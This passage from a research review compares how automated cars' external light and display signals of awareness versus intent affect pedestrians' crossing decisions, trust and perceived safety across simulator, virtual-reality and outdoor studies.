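People best understood interfaces that plainly showed what the car would do or what the pedestrian should do. Training improved comprehension of all six interfaces, including the eyes, but participants still disliked the unfamiliar, unintuitive ones after learning what they meant. They liked the WALK and DON'T WALK symbols most, which they already knew from traffic lights. Those symbols are advisory signals, which the German principles discourage.

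A comprehension test that asks what the car will do favours text such as "Yielding" over displayed eyes. Someone who understands "Yielding" knows that the car will stop, but someone who understands the eyes as "I see you" still can't tell, so her correct answer is "don't know". The American researchers gave participants only two options and concluded that this had produced overconfident answers. They recommend offering "yes", "no" and "don't know". The third option is essential for testing an awareness signal, because without it participants have to say whether the car will stop when the message doesn't tell them.

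The interACT project compared signals of awareness and intent more directly in a pedestrian simulator at BMW, and *Go Ahead, Please!* summarises the results. The study tested the project's three signals: the moving lit section, the slow pulse, and the pulse with the directed lamp. When participants had no explanation or earlier experience of the signals, they started to cross at about the same time whichever one they saw. When the researchers explained how the signals worked, crossing times improved for the slow pulse.

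This makes sense if people respond to what a signal means and not merely to the light. Without an explanation, the moving section and the pulse are both cyan lights on a car. Once people know what the signals mean, the pulse gives them a reason to cross. The moving section shows only that the car has detected them, so a sensible pedestrian will still wait for the car to slow down. An awareness signal may therefore benefit less from explanation than an intent signal, even when people learn both equally well.

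The BMW result supports that view only modestly. *Go Ahead, Please!* mentions no similar improvement for the combination, although the combination included the same pulse, so something other than meaning may have contributed. The study also provides little evidence on whether signals make people feel safer, because perceived safety was high in every group, including a control group that never encountered a signal, which left little room for improvement.

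### What an explanation changes

A virtual-reality experiment from 2026 measured the effect of explaining a car's light signal to pedestrians beforehand. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) and *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* both appear to describe this experiment, since they report the same sample and figures. Nineteen men and eleven women, aged 20 to 60, encountered a car that either yielded or drove past at a steady 50 km/h, with or without a strip of cyan light at the bottom of the windscreen. They encountered each combination eight times. Before the trials, half of them watched a three-minute video about the strip. All were asked to press a button when they believed the car was yielding to them.

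The moving bright segment appears only when the car yields, so it shows that the car is yielding, and its position shows to whom. It only implies that the car has detected that person. When the car is not yielding, the whole strip glows faintly whether or not the car has detected anyone. The experiment is therefore evidence about a signal of the car's intent, directed at a particular pedestrian.

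When the car yielded, people who had not seen the video pressed the button 0.48 seconds earlier with the strip than without it. The difference was 1.35 seconds for people who had seen the video. The video did not reliably change how soon people responded to a car without the strip, so it had not simply made them more decisive.

The ratings of perceived safety are harder to interpret. From the first trial, participants who had seen the video felt more than a point safer, on a seven-point scale, with the strip than without it. For the others, the difference began near zero, grew with every encounter and exceeded the trained group's towards the end. The researchers conclude that people gradually learned the meaning of the signal from experience. That is probably true, but the coefficients of their statistical model also show how the ratings of each car changed. The table gives the ratings calculated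 from these coefficients, relative to the untrained group's first rating of the car without the strip.

| Perceived safety of the yielding car (points on a seven-point scale) | First encounter | Eighth encounter |
|---|---|---|
| No video, car without the strip | 0 | −0.9 |
| No video, car with the strip | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Video, car without the strip | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Video, car with the strip | +0.4 | +0.3 |

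In the untrained group, the gap between the two cars' ratings widened by about 1.5 points, with about 0.9 of that coming from falling ratings of the plain car. The people who had watched the video rated the plain car low from the beginning. Once people expect a signal, a car that yields without one seems to make them uneasy. Each group had only 15 people, so the differences between the groups are imprecise. Still, part of the signal's apparent benefit may come from people feeling worse about cars without one, even though those cars yield just as reliably. This matters for any street where only some cars carry a signal.

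Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, used a real car to study the effect of explaining its display to pedestrians. A driver hidden behind mirror film drove a Toyota Prius around an underground car park at an average of 4 km/h. Thirty-two people aged 23 to 68 each crossed in front of it 20 times, and it stopped every time. In the first five crossings, a man at a dummy steering wheel waved them across. In the next five, his seat was empty. In the five after that, a display behind the windscreen showed a Japanese phrase once the car had stopped, meaning that the car would not move. The researchers then explained the display and ran the last five crossings.

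| Share of crossings after which people strongly agreed | Easy to predict the car's behaviour | Easy to understand its intention |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who waves | 56% | 59% |
| Empty seat, no display | 18% | 23% |
| Display, not explained | 43% | 54% |
| Display, explained | 61% | 66% |

After the explanation, people also trusted the driverless car about as much as the car with the waving driver, which they had not done before. This comparison is less reliable than the one in virtual reality because everyone went through the conditions in the same order. Participants had already seen the car stop 15 times before the explanation, five of them with the display, so some of the improvement after it may be due to practice.

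This experiment is relevant to awareness because of what the explanation contained. Liu and colleagues told participants that the display lit up after the car had stopped because it had detected a pedestrian, and that it would blink twice before the car moved off. With this explanation, the phrase on the display meant that the car was staying put for them. Before it, the phrase meant only that the car was staying put, and the researchers point out that someone could have thought the car had broken down. Learning that the car had detected a pedestrian may have contributed to the gain in trust, but so may learning that it would give a warning before departure, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

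Familiarity with a signal can partly replace an explanation of it. *Go Ahead, Please!* describes a simulator study at Leeds in which people started to cross earlier in front of a car that flashed its headlights, as drivers already do to let people go, than in front of one with a slowly pulsing light band. In simulator trials of these two signals, people crossed about a second earlier with the headlights. The new pulse had no effect until people had completed at least one block of 12 trials, and then they crossed only about 200 milliseconds earlier. A pedestrian who meets a signalling car once a month would need a year to get the same practice.

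### What a signal does to attention

A signal that people have to decode may take their eyes off the rest of the road. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tracked where people looked while they decided whether to cross. Sixty-one people aged 18 to 27 watched videos of a car that appeared 80 metres away at 50 km/h. After three seconds it either kept its speed or began to brake, stopping four metres short of the viewer five seconds later. The car came in five versions: with a driver, without one, with a text label saying that it was automated, with the label and a radar unit on the roof, and with the label, the radar and an animated icon on the grille. A moving pedestrian symbol meant that the car was yielding, and a flashing vehicle symbol meant that it was not. The icon signalled what the car intended to do, but nothing on the car showed that it had detected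 anybody.

When the car yielded, people pressed the key after 7.5 seconds on average if the car had the icon, and after about 8.6 seconds in every other version. The car stopped at eight seconds, so with the icon the typical decision came just before the stop instead of just after it. Having a driver in the car made no difference to these times, although he sat still throughout and never looked at the viewer.

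The label attracted attention but did not change when participants pressed the key, although 68% said after the experiment that it was important to their decisions. People looked more often at the yielding cars with the label, or with the label and the radar, than at the car with the icon. Lyu and colleagues attribute some of this to the radar, but participants looked at the roof, where the radar was, in only about 8% of trials. The extra glances fell mainly on the bonnet, where the label was, so the text is the likelier cause. The few glances at the roof also count against putting an awareness signal there, as Mercedes did, although a light would attract more glances than a dark piece of equipment.

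The researchers conclude that a clear icon reduces the visual load on pedestrians. Some of the reduction may occur because people who decide a second earlier have less time to look at the car. But the average glance was also shorter with the icon, which a shorter wait does not explain as easily.

When the car that kept its speed flashed the vehicle symbol, people rated its message as clearer, but a slightly larger share of them chose to cross in front of it. This may be chance, since the average decision times did not differ reliably. If it is not, some viewers may have taken any lit symbol on a driverless car as a sign that the car had detected them and would drive carefully.

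Unlike Lyu's study, which used an otherwise empty road, *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) included other traffic. Forty people aged 21 to 30 wore a headset and acted as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver in turn. As pedestrians, they stood beside a two-lane road with both automated and ordinary cars, and after 18 seconds an automated car in the near lane stopped for them. On half of the runs, the car had a cyan light band that pulsed to show that it was yielding, which is also an intent signal. For the third variable, which the researchers call "distraction", other pedestrians stood nearby in one version and a cyclist rode across the participant's path in another. Nobody had a phone or a second task.

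Across all three roles, people felt safer with the light, giving an average rating of 1.62 compared with 0.64 without it, on a scale from −3 to +3. The light also raised trust and lowered mental effort. It did not change how long pedestrians waited before stepping into the road or the total time they took. They did wait longer when the cyclist was there, about 18 seconds compared with 13 to 14 seconds when he was not. Pedestrians divided their gaze between the automated car and everything else in about the same way with and without the light.

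A likely reason is that the light began to blink only when the car had fully stopped, which people could already see. Participants complained that the light came late. In Lyu's videos, the icon appeared as the car began to brake, and people decided a second sooner. The American agency's participants also understood a yielding car better when its signal changed at the start of braking.

Colley and colleagues write that they left the light unexplained to see whether it was intuitive. But they told participants, in an introductory text that they reproduce, that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. They also told pedestrians that one of the vehicles would stop. The favourable ratings therefore come from people who knew what the blinking meant and expected a car to yield, so the ratings are weak evidence of how intuitive the light is.

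*The effect of cognitive load*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports that people shifted their focus away from a stopping car soonest after a light-based signal. This might help on a two-lane road, because the pedestrian can turn to the far lane, where the next car may not stop. But she might also stop watching the near car and be slow to notice if it moved off again. The thesis found no evidence that extra mental load made any type of signal less effective, but the added load may have been too small to matter.

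### What a simulated street leaves out

Pressing the button too early in a laboratory puts nobody in danger. The men in Tokyo chose to cross in front of a moving cart many times, and they probably would not have taken the same chances on the campus road itself. A comparison between two signals can still be valid if the lack of danger makes people equally bold with both, but not if fear changes how much weight they give to a signal. A frightened pedestrian may wait until the wheels have stopped turning, whatever the lamp shows, and a saving of 1.35 seconds measured in a headset could then disappear at a real kerb.

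The same absence of danger lets researchers use simulators to study hazardous cases, such as a signal that lights up for the wrong person or a car that slows for a reason other than the pedestrian. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?*, for example, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) had 30 people face a car that slowed either for them or for the traffic ahead. No outdoor experiment could let participants freely step in front of a car they wrongly thought was stopping for them.

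Participants in a laboratory also pay more attention to a signal than they would outside. They know that a car is coming, that it may display something new and that the experimenter wants a decision about it, and they repeat the encounter dozens of times within an hour. Even the busier scenes of Colley's group lasted less than half a minute each and contained a single car that would stop. Someone walking home with a child, a phone and a bag of shopping may never look at the windscreen. In the directional strip experiment, as its researchers note, there was only one pedestrian in the scene, so it was always obvious for whom the car was yielding and there was no confusion for the pointing to resolve.

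Ordinary monitors and headsets cannot reproduce the brightness of a sunlit street or the reflection of the sky in a windscreen, so a lamp that stands out on a screen may be invisible at noon. Distance makes the lamp even harder to see. A lit section 20 centimetres wide, seen from 40 metres, covers about 0.3 degrees of the visual field, a little over half the width of the full moon. To read it as an awareness signal, a pedestrian must both notice it and judge whether it is to the left or right of centre. One of Colley's participants asked for a colour that would show up better on a white car, even though the test was in virtual reality, without sunlight on the display. When interACT tested its signals on a track, only a few participants noticed the lamp meant to show that the car had seen them.

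## Outdoor experiments with a hidden driver

Outdoor experiments show people a signal in daylight, on a car that could hurt them, but researchers have less control over the conditions. Vans park in the way, strangers walk through a trial, and a driver cannot brake identically every time. The best outdoor comparison of signals that mean "I saw you" and "I'm letting you go ahead" comes from *Go Ahead, Please!*, in which 30 people in Munich, most of them students and none older than 30, crossed in front of a BMW that seemed empty.

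### Two messages on the same car

Participants, who thought they were testing GPS tracking, walked the same circuit repeatedly. Each met the car 12 times, three times with each signal and three times with none, in random order. The signal came on when the car was 7 metres away and began to brake from 20 km/h. The car stopped 4 metres from the participant.

| Signal | Mean crossing initiation time | Time saved | Significantly faster than no signal? |
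|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s | – | – |
| Awareness band (a lit section that follows the pedestrian) | 1.71 s | 0.59 s | No |
| Intent band (a slow pulse) | 1.41 s | 0.89 s | Yes |
| Intent band plus awareness lamp | 1.54 s | 0.76 s | Yes |

The researchers recommend the intent band, but the results in the table do not show that the awareness band did nothing. On average, the awareness band saved two-thirds as much time as the intent band, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them. The experiment could not rule out that the awareness band has no effect, or that it works as well as the intent band.

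The degrees of freedom in the test of crossing times imply that only about 23 people contributed to it. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty if we assume that the differences between conditions varied about equally from person to person. After correcting for six comparisons, the awareness band's true saving could be anything from nothing to about 1.2 seconds. The intent band could be anywhere from 0.9 seconds faster than the awareness band to 0.3 seconds slower. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to detect some real differences.

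The researchers also lost a large part of their data. Participants met the car at two places on the circuit, and the encounters at one of them went so poorly that the researchers discarded the recordings. They also excluded one participant for walking the course without paying any attention to traffic.

The distances in *Go Ahead, Please!* imply that the car went from 20 km/h to a standstill in 3 metres, which would take about 1.1 seconds and require braking at more than 5 m/s². That is much harder than an electric car normally brakes by recovering energy through its motor, which is how the researchers say the driver slowed the BMW. The car may already have been slower when it reached the 7-metre line, or one of the distances may be approximate. If the figures are right, the car had usually stopped before the participant took a step, whichever signal it showed. The signals would then mostly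 have shortened people's hesitation in front of a stationary car rather than helped them judge a moving one.

Because the car stopped on every run, participants could learn to expect it to stop. The random order spread this learning across the conditions, so it should not have favoured one signal over another. But the learning probably changed how useful the awareness band was. Someone who had seen the car stop eight times out of eight could take a signal that it had seen them to mean that it would stop, an inference that would not hold on an ordinary street.

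The awareness band's slower average time has two plausible explanations. The researchers suggest that people needed a moment to infer that a car that had seen them would let them cross. The band may also have been hard to notice, since six people complained that it did not stand out and some called it a "small green bar". Its design adds to this problem because the lit section moves only when the pedestrian does, so someone waiting at the kerb sees a short strip of light that hardly moves. By the time she walks and the light follows her, she has already decided to cross and is probably looking ahead.

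Comparing the combined signal with the pulse alone should have shown whether signalling awareness adds anything once people know that the car will yield. People started 0.13 seconds later with the combination, a difference well within chance. But only 13 people mentioned the lamp when the researchers asked what they had noticed, compared with 27 for each of the bands. Three took it for a camera. Most participants therefore experienced the combination as just the pulse, so the comparison provides very little evidence about the value of adding an awareness signal. It also did not test whether the lamp could single out one person, because the researchers left the aperture fully open.

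### Letting the car do the detecting

Before this experiment, the same university had tested the interACT signals with a hidden driver on a test track. According to the summary in *Go Ahead, Please!*, crossing times did not differ between the signals, nor did the time people took to recognise what the car would do. Participants ranked the intent band first and the awareness band a close second.

The project's other track test used no hidden driver. *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs* (Horn, Madigan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test near Turin with a Jeep that steered and braked itself and switched on its light when it detected a pedestrian. A safety driver sat in plain view. The 24 participants, all employees of the carmaker's research centre, stepped into the detection zone when the car was roughly 10, 15 or 20 metres away. They raised an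 arm as soon as they felt safe to cross, but did not cross. The light, which nobody explained to them, was either a full band that pulsed to signal that the car was yielding, or a 35-centimetre section that glowed in the participant's direction to signal awareness.

Neither light affected when people raised their arms or helped them notice sooner that the car was braking. The Jeep's low speed may explain this. It never exceeded about 13 km/h, so from 20 metres away it needed more than five seconds to arrive. At that distance, most participants were willing to cross before it began to brake, so a signal could add little. Horn and colleagues suggest that differences might appear at higher speeds. Tango (2020), presenting interACT's results, likewise concluded that the effects of external signals depend heavily on the situation.

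The Turin test weakens one explanation for the Munich result, that a small lit section is hard to see in daylight. Horn and colleagues asked participants to raise an arm when they saw the light. Participants spotted the short awareness section from further away than the full band, at least in the 15-metre and 20-metre conditions. The researchers had expected the full band to be easier to see, and think the section stood out because it moved against the dark strip. But the Turin participants knew to look for a light, and the researchers had covered the bonnet in black to improve the contrast. The Munich participants thought they were testing GPS and saw the light on an ordinary bonnet.

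### What people take a light to mean

After the trials, Horn and colleagues asked participants how they had interpreted each light. People could give more than one answer.

| Interpretation | Full pulsing band, meant as intent (29 answers) | Short section, meant as awareness (24 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The car has detected me, or me and my position | 13 | 14 |
| The car is braking | 5 | 3 |
| It is safe to cross | 4 | 2 |
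| Something else | 3 | 0 |
| No interpretation | 4 | 5 |

Participants most often took the intent signal to mean that the car had detected them. They were more or less right, because the band did come on when the sensors found somebody. A light that appears just as a person steps up to the road looks like a response to that person, whatever its designer meant by the pulse. The short section also gave information about position, and one participant said it was "like an eye".

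This makes the comparisons between the two bands harder to interpret. The Munich researchers also did not explain their signals until the end of the walk. If many of their participants read the pulse as "it has seen me", the experiment compared two lights with overlapping meanings, and the similar crossing times are not surprising. A car maker that fits only an intent signal may therefore already be giving pedestrians much of the reassurance of an awareness signal.

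People who have learned the official meaning of an intent signal still conclude that the car has seen them. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, fitted a strip of white-yellow light to the top of a Volvo's windscreen. The middle of the strip was lit while the car drove itself, and the light spread outwards when the car was about to yield. No part of it pointed at anyone. After the researchers had explained what the light meant, participants said that it "showed clearly it has noticed me" and that it was "almost like having eye contact with the driver". Several took the change in the light as evidence that the sensors were working.

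Passers-by with no instructions or task are much less likely to feel that the signals are meant for them. In *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI*, Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019) drove a Ford van with a light bar on its roof around a university parking area in Chemnitz for three days. A seat cover hid the driver on some drives but not on others. The bar shone steadily to show that the van was driving itself, flashed to show that it was approaching, or swept from side to side to show that pedestrians could cross. Interviewers stopped 173 people who had just seen the van and knew nothing about the study.

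Most of them (89%) had noticed the light, but 86% did not believe it was meant for them. Asked what it meant, 38% had no idea, 22% thought it was some kind of warning and 16% associated it with the police. Eight people guessed that the van was detecting objects or obstacles. None of the lights was an awareness signal, and nobody has a reason to feel singled out by a display that looks the same to the whole car park. Still, the 86% figure matters more for awareness signals than for the other messages, because people can use "This car is driving itself" even if they don't think it is meant for them, but they can't use "I have seen you" that way.

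The setting probably explains the difference from Turin, where one person stood beside an empty track and the light came on as that person stepped forward. In Chemnitz, many students were walking between the canteen and the rest of the campus, and 17% of those interviewed reported no interaction with the van at all. Real streets are more like Chemnitz, so a test with one pedestrian overstates how well people recognise that a signal is for them.

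Hensch and colleagues also filmed pedestrians from inside the van to measure how much of the time they faced it. People looked towards the van for longer when its light flashed or swept than when it was steady or off, but they looked no longer with the steady light than with no light. The cameras recorded more than 1,500 people, but the analysis covers only 389, because the researchers excluded anyone whose head they could not see clearly and anyone who never looked at the van or never looked away from it. The result therefore shows that moving lights hold the attention of people who glance at a vehicle, but not whether such lights make more people glance at it, which would matter more for someone about to step out without looking.

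It is also unclear whether looking longer is a benefit. Many of these people could not work out what the light meant, so they may have spent some of the extra time puzzling over it. The study did not examine whether the light changed how they crossed.

### An eye that opens when the car has seen somebody

For *Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians* (2019), Wang, Motamedi and colleagues mounted a display just over a metre wide on the roof of a Ford saloon at a University of California, Berkeley research site. Open eyes on the display meant that the car was aware of the pedestrian, and closed eyes meant that it was not. The researchers compared the eyes with intent signals in words, such as "Stopping" and "Stopped", and with advisory signals, which were the raised hand and walking figure used on American pedestrian lights.

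Closed eyes avoid the ambiguity of an unlit lamp because they are a visible message. A car could show them until it detects someone.

Six people took part in a preliminary phase and ten in the main phase, where the average age was 26. Each of the ten completed 18 trials, six at each of three crosswalks. At each crosswalk, they met the automated car with words, symbols, eyes and a blank display. In the other two trials, they met an ordinary car with a visible driver and an automated car that did not stop. The driver of the automated car wore a costume shaped like a car seat.

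Participants began with their backs to the car and turned round when it was about 64 metres away, travelling at up to 24 km/h. They pressed one key when they started looking and another when they would have crossed. They stayed on the pavement for safety.

On average, people decided after 9.06 seconds with the ordinary car and after 11.16 seconds with the eyes. The other three conditions fell in between, and the differences were not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that external displays do not change decision time, but ten participants are too few to support that conclusion. The preliminary phase had produced almost the same gap, with 9.16 seconds for the ordinary car and 11.12 seconds for the eyes, so the eyes may slow people down. Part of the gap may also come from the missing driver, because the ordinary car was the only condition with a visible driver.

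On average, participants decided only after the car had begun to slow. At a steady 24 km/h, the car would have taken about six seconds after participants turned round to reach the point where it began to brake, some 22 metres from the crosswalk, so even the quickest average decision came about three seconds into the braking. Participants said the car's speed was their most important source of information. They cited speed together with the display in 60% of trials with words, 53% with symbols and 40% with eyes.

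The ratings were clearer. Participants rated the eyes significantly below the words and symbols for effectiveness, ease, usefulness, safety and trust. They found neither the open nor the closed eyes helpful in 60% of trials with eyes, compared with 43% for the symbols. Words were rated highest, averaging 5.4 out of 7 for safety and 5.3 for trust.

Poor comprehension explains only part of this. People failed to understand the closed eyes 27% of the time, but they understood the open eyes 90% of the time, as often as the word "Stopping". They misunderstood the blinking hand more often than either version of the eyes, yet still preferred the symbols overall. One participant, who said "You see me, so what?", understood the message but could not see what to do with it.

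Wang and colleagues are probably right that awareness was less useful to these participants than intent or advice. But their experiment cannot establish how much of the difference was due to the message itself, because the car signalled its intent in plain English and its awareness in a drawing. Showing the words "I see you" on the same display would have separated the effect of the message from the effect of its form. The task also favoured messages about stopping, since participants only had to decide when to cross.

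In a follow-up, the researchers tried to improve the eyes by crossing them out when the car had not detected the pedestrian, or by moving the eyeballs from side to side when it had. Ten people watched videos of these versions and of several other designs. Most were still unsure what the eyes meant, and they found words, symbols and a display of the car's speed more helpful.

The experiment was also meant to show where people looked, but the eye tracker barely worked outdoors. Sunlight overwhelmed its infrared cameras, and participants' pupils kept changing size with the brightness. Usable recordings came from two of the ten people in the main phase and one of the six in the preliminary phase. The two people in the main phase looked most at the display when it showed words, while the person in the preliminary phase looked most at the symbols. Wang and colleagues suggest that people look more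 at displays they understand. Three people are far too few to support this, and people may look longer at words simply because reading takes time.

### Do the signals make people feel safer?

*Go Ahead, Please!* reports high perceived safety for all three signals. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the awareness band 4.28, the intent band 4.24 and the combination with the lamp 3.90. The researchers infer that having a signal made people feel safe, but they have no rating of the car without one. People who had just watched a slow car stop for them 12 times might have given it a 4 even without a signal.

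The researchers report no significant difference among the three signals, with 2.55 and 38.78 degrees of freedom. In a test of this kind, the first number cannot exceed the number of conditions minus one, which here is 2. At least one of the printed figures must be wrong, so the test result is best left aside. The averages show no sign that people felt less safe with the awareness band than with the intent band.

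Participants in the Turin test did answer questions about the car without a signal. *Go Ahead, Please!*, summarizing interACT's results, suggests that the awareness band in particular may make people more confident and comfortable than no signal, without changing their crossing decisions. The ratings that Horn and colleagues published later do not support this.

| Average rating out of 10 | No signal | Awareness section | Full intent band |
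|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe, car at 10 m | 8.88 | 8.88 | 8.92 |
| Felt safe, car at 15 m | 9.38 | 9.00 | 9.29 |
| Felt safe, car at 20 m | 9.21 | 9.33 | 9.33 |
| Confident in decision, car at 10 m | 8.96 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Confident in decision, car at 15 m | 9.17 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Confident in decision, car at 20 m | 9.38 | 9.38 | 9.33 |

None of these differences is significant, and they do not consistently favour either light. The scores are so close to the maximum that a benefit would have been hard to detect. A signal that the car has seen them might still make pedestrians more comfortable, perhaps if the car were faster or the pedestrians more nervous, but the Turin experiment does not provide evidence of this.

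In Chemnitz, too, perceived safety did not differ reliably between the lights, or between the van with a light and without one. People felt slightly safer when the driver was not hidden, but that result only just reached significance. Barely half of the people in that condition reported seeing a driver, so it is unclear what they were responding to. When Hensch and colleagues asked people why they had felt safe, the most common answer was that they had perceived no danger. Others mentioned the van's low speed and its distance.

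Habibovic and colleagues found a much larger effect with a light strip that signaled the car's status and intent. In a parking garage in Gothenburg, 24 people crossed in front of a Volvo that approached at about 12 km/h and stopped. The real driver sat on the right, while a second person sat behind a dummy wheel on the left. This person looked at the pedestrian when the car was supposedly under manual control and read a newspaper when it was supposedly driving itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median safety rating for the approaching car was 5 with the attentive driver, 3 with the newspaper reader and no signal, and 5 with the newspaper reader and the light strip.

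Participants felt less safe when the apparent driver was reading a newspaper, and the signal restored their sense of safety. An empty seat might have reduced it less, since a person who appears to be driving while reading is alarming in a way that a missing driver is not. Participants had also had nine practice encounters and an explanation of the strip before the main ratings, so they knew what information they lacked when it stayed dark. In the virtual-reality experiment with the directional strip, people who knew the signal likewise rated a car without it poorly. Some of the two-point gain in Gothenburg may therefore reflect a worse opinion of the unlit car.

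In a recent German experiment, reported in *From Visions to Reality*, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) taught 43 people that a steady cyan band meant the vehicle was driving itself and that a slow pulse meant it would also yield. When the vehicle stopped with only the steady band lit, people rated the safety of its behaviour at 4.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.88 when it stopped with no light and 5.73 when it showed the pulse. The researchers think participants who saw the steady band were waiting for the pulse. A status signal alone can leave people more uneasy than no signal if they have learned to expect another message from the same lamp.

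### When people respond to the light before the brakes

In Munich, the signal and the braking had begun together, but Lau and colleagues separated them. On a test track in Braunschweig, a Mercedes van with a blacked-out windscreen approached from the right at 30 km/h. In the trials with an intent signal, the pulse began when the van was 27.5 metres away. The driver began to brake either at that point or after the van had travelled another 7.5 metres, and the van stopped 7.5 metres from the pedestrian. Participants wore ear muffs so they could not hear the electric motor slowing the van. The researchers asked them to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield.

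People stepped out 1.52 seconds after braking began when the pulse was on, compared with 2.50 seconds with no light and 2.66 seconds with the steady band. The difference of about a second is similar to the intent band's 0.89 seconds in Munich, from a larger sample and with a faster vehicle. The steady band did not make people step out sooner, which suggests that they responded to the message that the van would yield and not merely to a lit lamp.

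With the pulse on, people started crossing 1.96 seconds after braking began if the van braked early, and 1.08 seconds after if it braked late. The late braking point was 7.5 metres further on, a distance the van covers in 0.9 seconds at 30 km/h. Measured from the start of the pulse, the two times are therefore almost identical, at 1.96 and 1.98 seconds. Participants seem to have timed their step from the light, whether or not the van had begun to slow. Seven of them set off in the late-braking trials before the van braked at all.

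That is the early announcement de Winter and Dodou had in mind, and it is risky if the vehicle changes its plan. An awareness signal could come on just as early, but it would give a pedestrian no reason to start crossing before the van slows down.

The hardest question for these experiments is whether signalling awareness helps once the pulse is there. Too few people noticed the lamp in Munich for that experiment to settle it. Lau and colleagues describe a better attempt by Faas and colleagues in 2020, in which a real car approached at 30 km/h and used a light band to show its status, its intent and its detection of the pedestrian. The detection signal followed people as they crossed, to imitate eye contact. People felt safer and trusted the car more with an external signal than without one, but when they started to cross did not differ significantly between the conditions. They tended to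 take longer to cross when the car showed all three messages than when it showed only its status. In interviews, some said that the added detection signal was too much information and drew too much of their attention. A light that keeps following a pedestrian after she has stepped out gives her something to watch when she should be checking the next lane.

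## What people say they want from the signal, and why

When researchers ask people whether a driverless car should show that it has seen them, most say yes. But some pedestrians who met a car with a detection light found the light distracting. People's answers depend a lot on what they had seen beforehand, and on whether they were asked about the message or about a particular light.

### Important, but less important than intent

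Mahadevan and colleagues began by asking people to design the signals themselves. Ten participants, all with some experience of interface design, received a drawing of a car at a crossing and labels for parts such as lamps, displays and loudspeakers. They had half an hour to sketch three interfaces each, and produced 34 usable designs. Every design signalled intent, and 22 also signalled awareness.

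The researchers concluded that awareness and intent both matter, and that intent matters slightly more. But they had asked for designs that communicated both, so the 22 designs that included awareness do not show that people would have thought of it unprompted. The 12 that left it out despite the instructions are more informative. Their designers may have thought that a car that signals it will stop has obviously seen someone.

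The team then tested four prototypes with 20 people, ten facing the Segway and ten facing the car. Participants first met the vehicle without an interface, then with each prototype in random order. For each version, the vehicle stopped once and drove on once. All 20 participants called both awareness and intent important. When asked to compare the two, 6 of 10 in the Segway test and 7 of 10 in the car test rated intent higher.

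Thirteen of the 20 participants chose intent. If everyone had tossed a coin, 13 or more would have chosen it about 13% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The participants' explanations are more persuasive. One said that once a driver sees you, you expect him to slow down, "but you never know".

Participants rated all four prototypes above the bare vehicle and made fewer wrong crossing decisions with them. Practice may explain some of this, since the bare vehicle always came first. Because every prototype combined the two messages, the ratings cannot show how much the awareness message contributed.

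People's favourite prototypes give some hint of the form they want the signal to take. In the Segway test, six people chose the prototype in which a phone said "I can see you", a mechanical hand waved and roadside lights changed colour. In the car test, five chose the one in which the car said "I see you" and the same roadside lights changed colour. The prototype that both groups most often ranked last had an animated face, whose eyes turned towards the participant while a phone vibrated to signal that it was safe to cross. This was partly because people were not always sure they had felt the vibration. But the face was also a poor cue in itself, and one person could not tell whether its eyes were meant for "me or someone next to me".

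### "An obvious gimmick"

*External HMI for self-driving vehicles* (Faas, Mathis and Baumann, 2020) came closer to testing what awareness adds. This is the experiment in which some people found the detection light distracting. Its 59 participants met a simulated driverless vehicle either at an intersection without traffic lights or in a parking lot. Each person saw five versions of the vehicle: one with no display, one with a status signal, and three that added awareness, intent or both to the status signal.

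In both settings, people trusted the vehicle more and felt safer when it had a display than when it had none. Any display also made the vehicle seem more intelligent and easier to understand. Most of this improvement came from the status signal, which participants said explained why nobody was driving. Adding an intent signal further improved ratings of intelligence, transparency and user experience, and participants said it made them feel even safer. Adding an awareness signal to the status signal did not further improve how people felt, and it made traffic flow worse. Participants regarded it as an "obvious gimmick".

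This is better evidence than the Calgary ratings, because the same people judged the vehicle with and without the awareness signal. But they always saw that signal together with a status signal, so the experiment cannot show how people would feel about a car that signaled only that it had seen them. Some of the status signal's benefit could also come from reassurance about awareness, since people who learn that a computer is driving may assume that it is watching for pedestrians.

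### Why the two studies disagree

Participants in both studies valued signals of intent over signals of awareness. The results differ on whether awareness is worth signalling at all, and the wording of the question probably explains much of that difference. Mahadevan's participants rated how important the message was, while Faas's reacted to a light that conveyed it. A pedestrian can care a great deal about being seen and still have no use for a light that confirms it.

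The other displays matter too. In Calgary, people compared the prototypes with a vehicle that had no signals. In the later study, the status signal had already explained why the car had no driver, which was the strangest thing about it, before the awareness signal could help.

Braking is a less convincing explanation. Faas's participants crossed in front of the car, so it must have given way to them on those runs, and a car that slows for someone has evidently detected them. A light with the same message would then be literally "obvious". But Mahadevan's vehicles also slowed early and stopped well short of the crossing, and nine of ten participants named speed and stopping distance as reasons for their confidence in the bare vehicle. The difference is that Mahadevan's vehicles drove on in half of the runs, and participants knew that they might. People who are unsure whether a car will stop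 have more reason to welcome any information about it.

The form of the signal may also have contributed. The prototypes that people liked in Calgary expressed awareness in plain words, but the car in the later experiment used a light that followed people as they crossed. "Gimmick" may have referred more to the moving light than to the message.

### People who had met driverless shuttles

Both experiments showed people something they had never encountered. Merat, Louw and colleagues surveyed 664 people who had ridden in small driverless shuttles and shared streets or a campus with them, and reported the results in *What externally presented information do VRUs require*. ("VRUs" are vulnerable road users, here pedestrians and cyclists.) The shuttles ran in La Rochelle, Lausanne and Trikala, Greece, between 2014 and 2016, at about 10 km/h and with an operator on board. The respondents were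 not especially keen on new technology, since only 17% said they were usually among the first to try it.

Participants rated the importance of five pieces of information on a five-point scale, once for a street where the shuttle had a marked lane and once for a space it shared with everybody else.

| Information about the shuttle | Shared space, no markings | Marked lane |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 |
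| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 |
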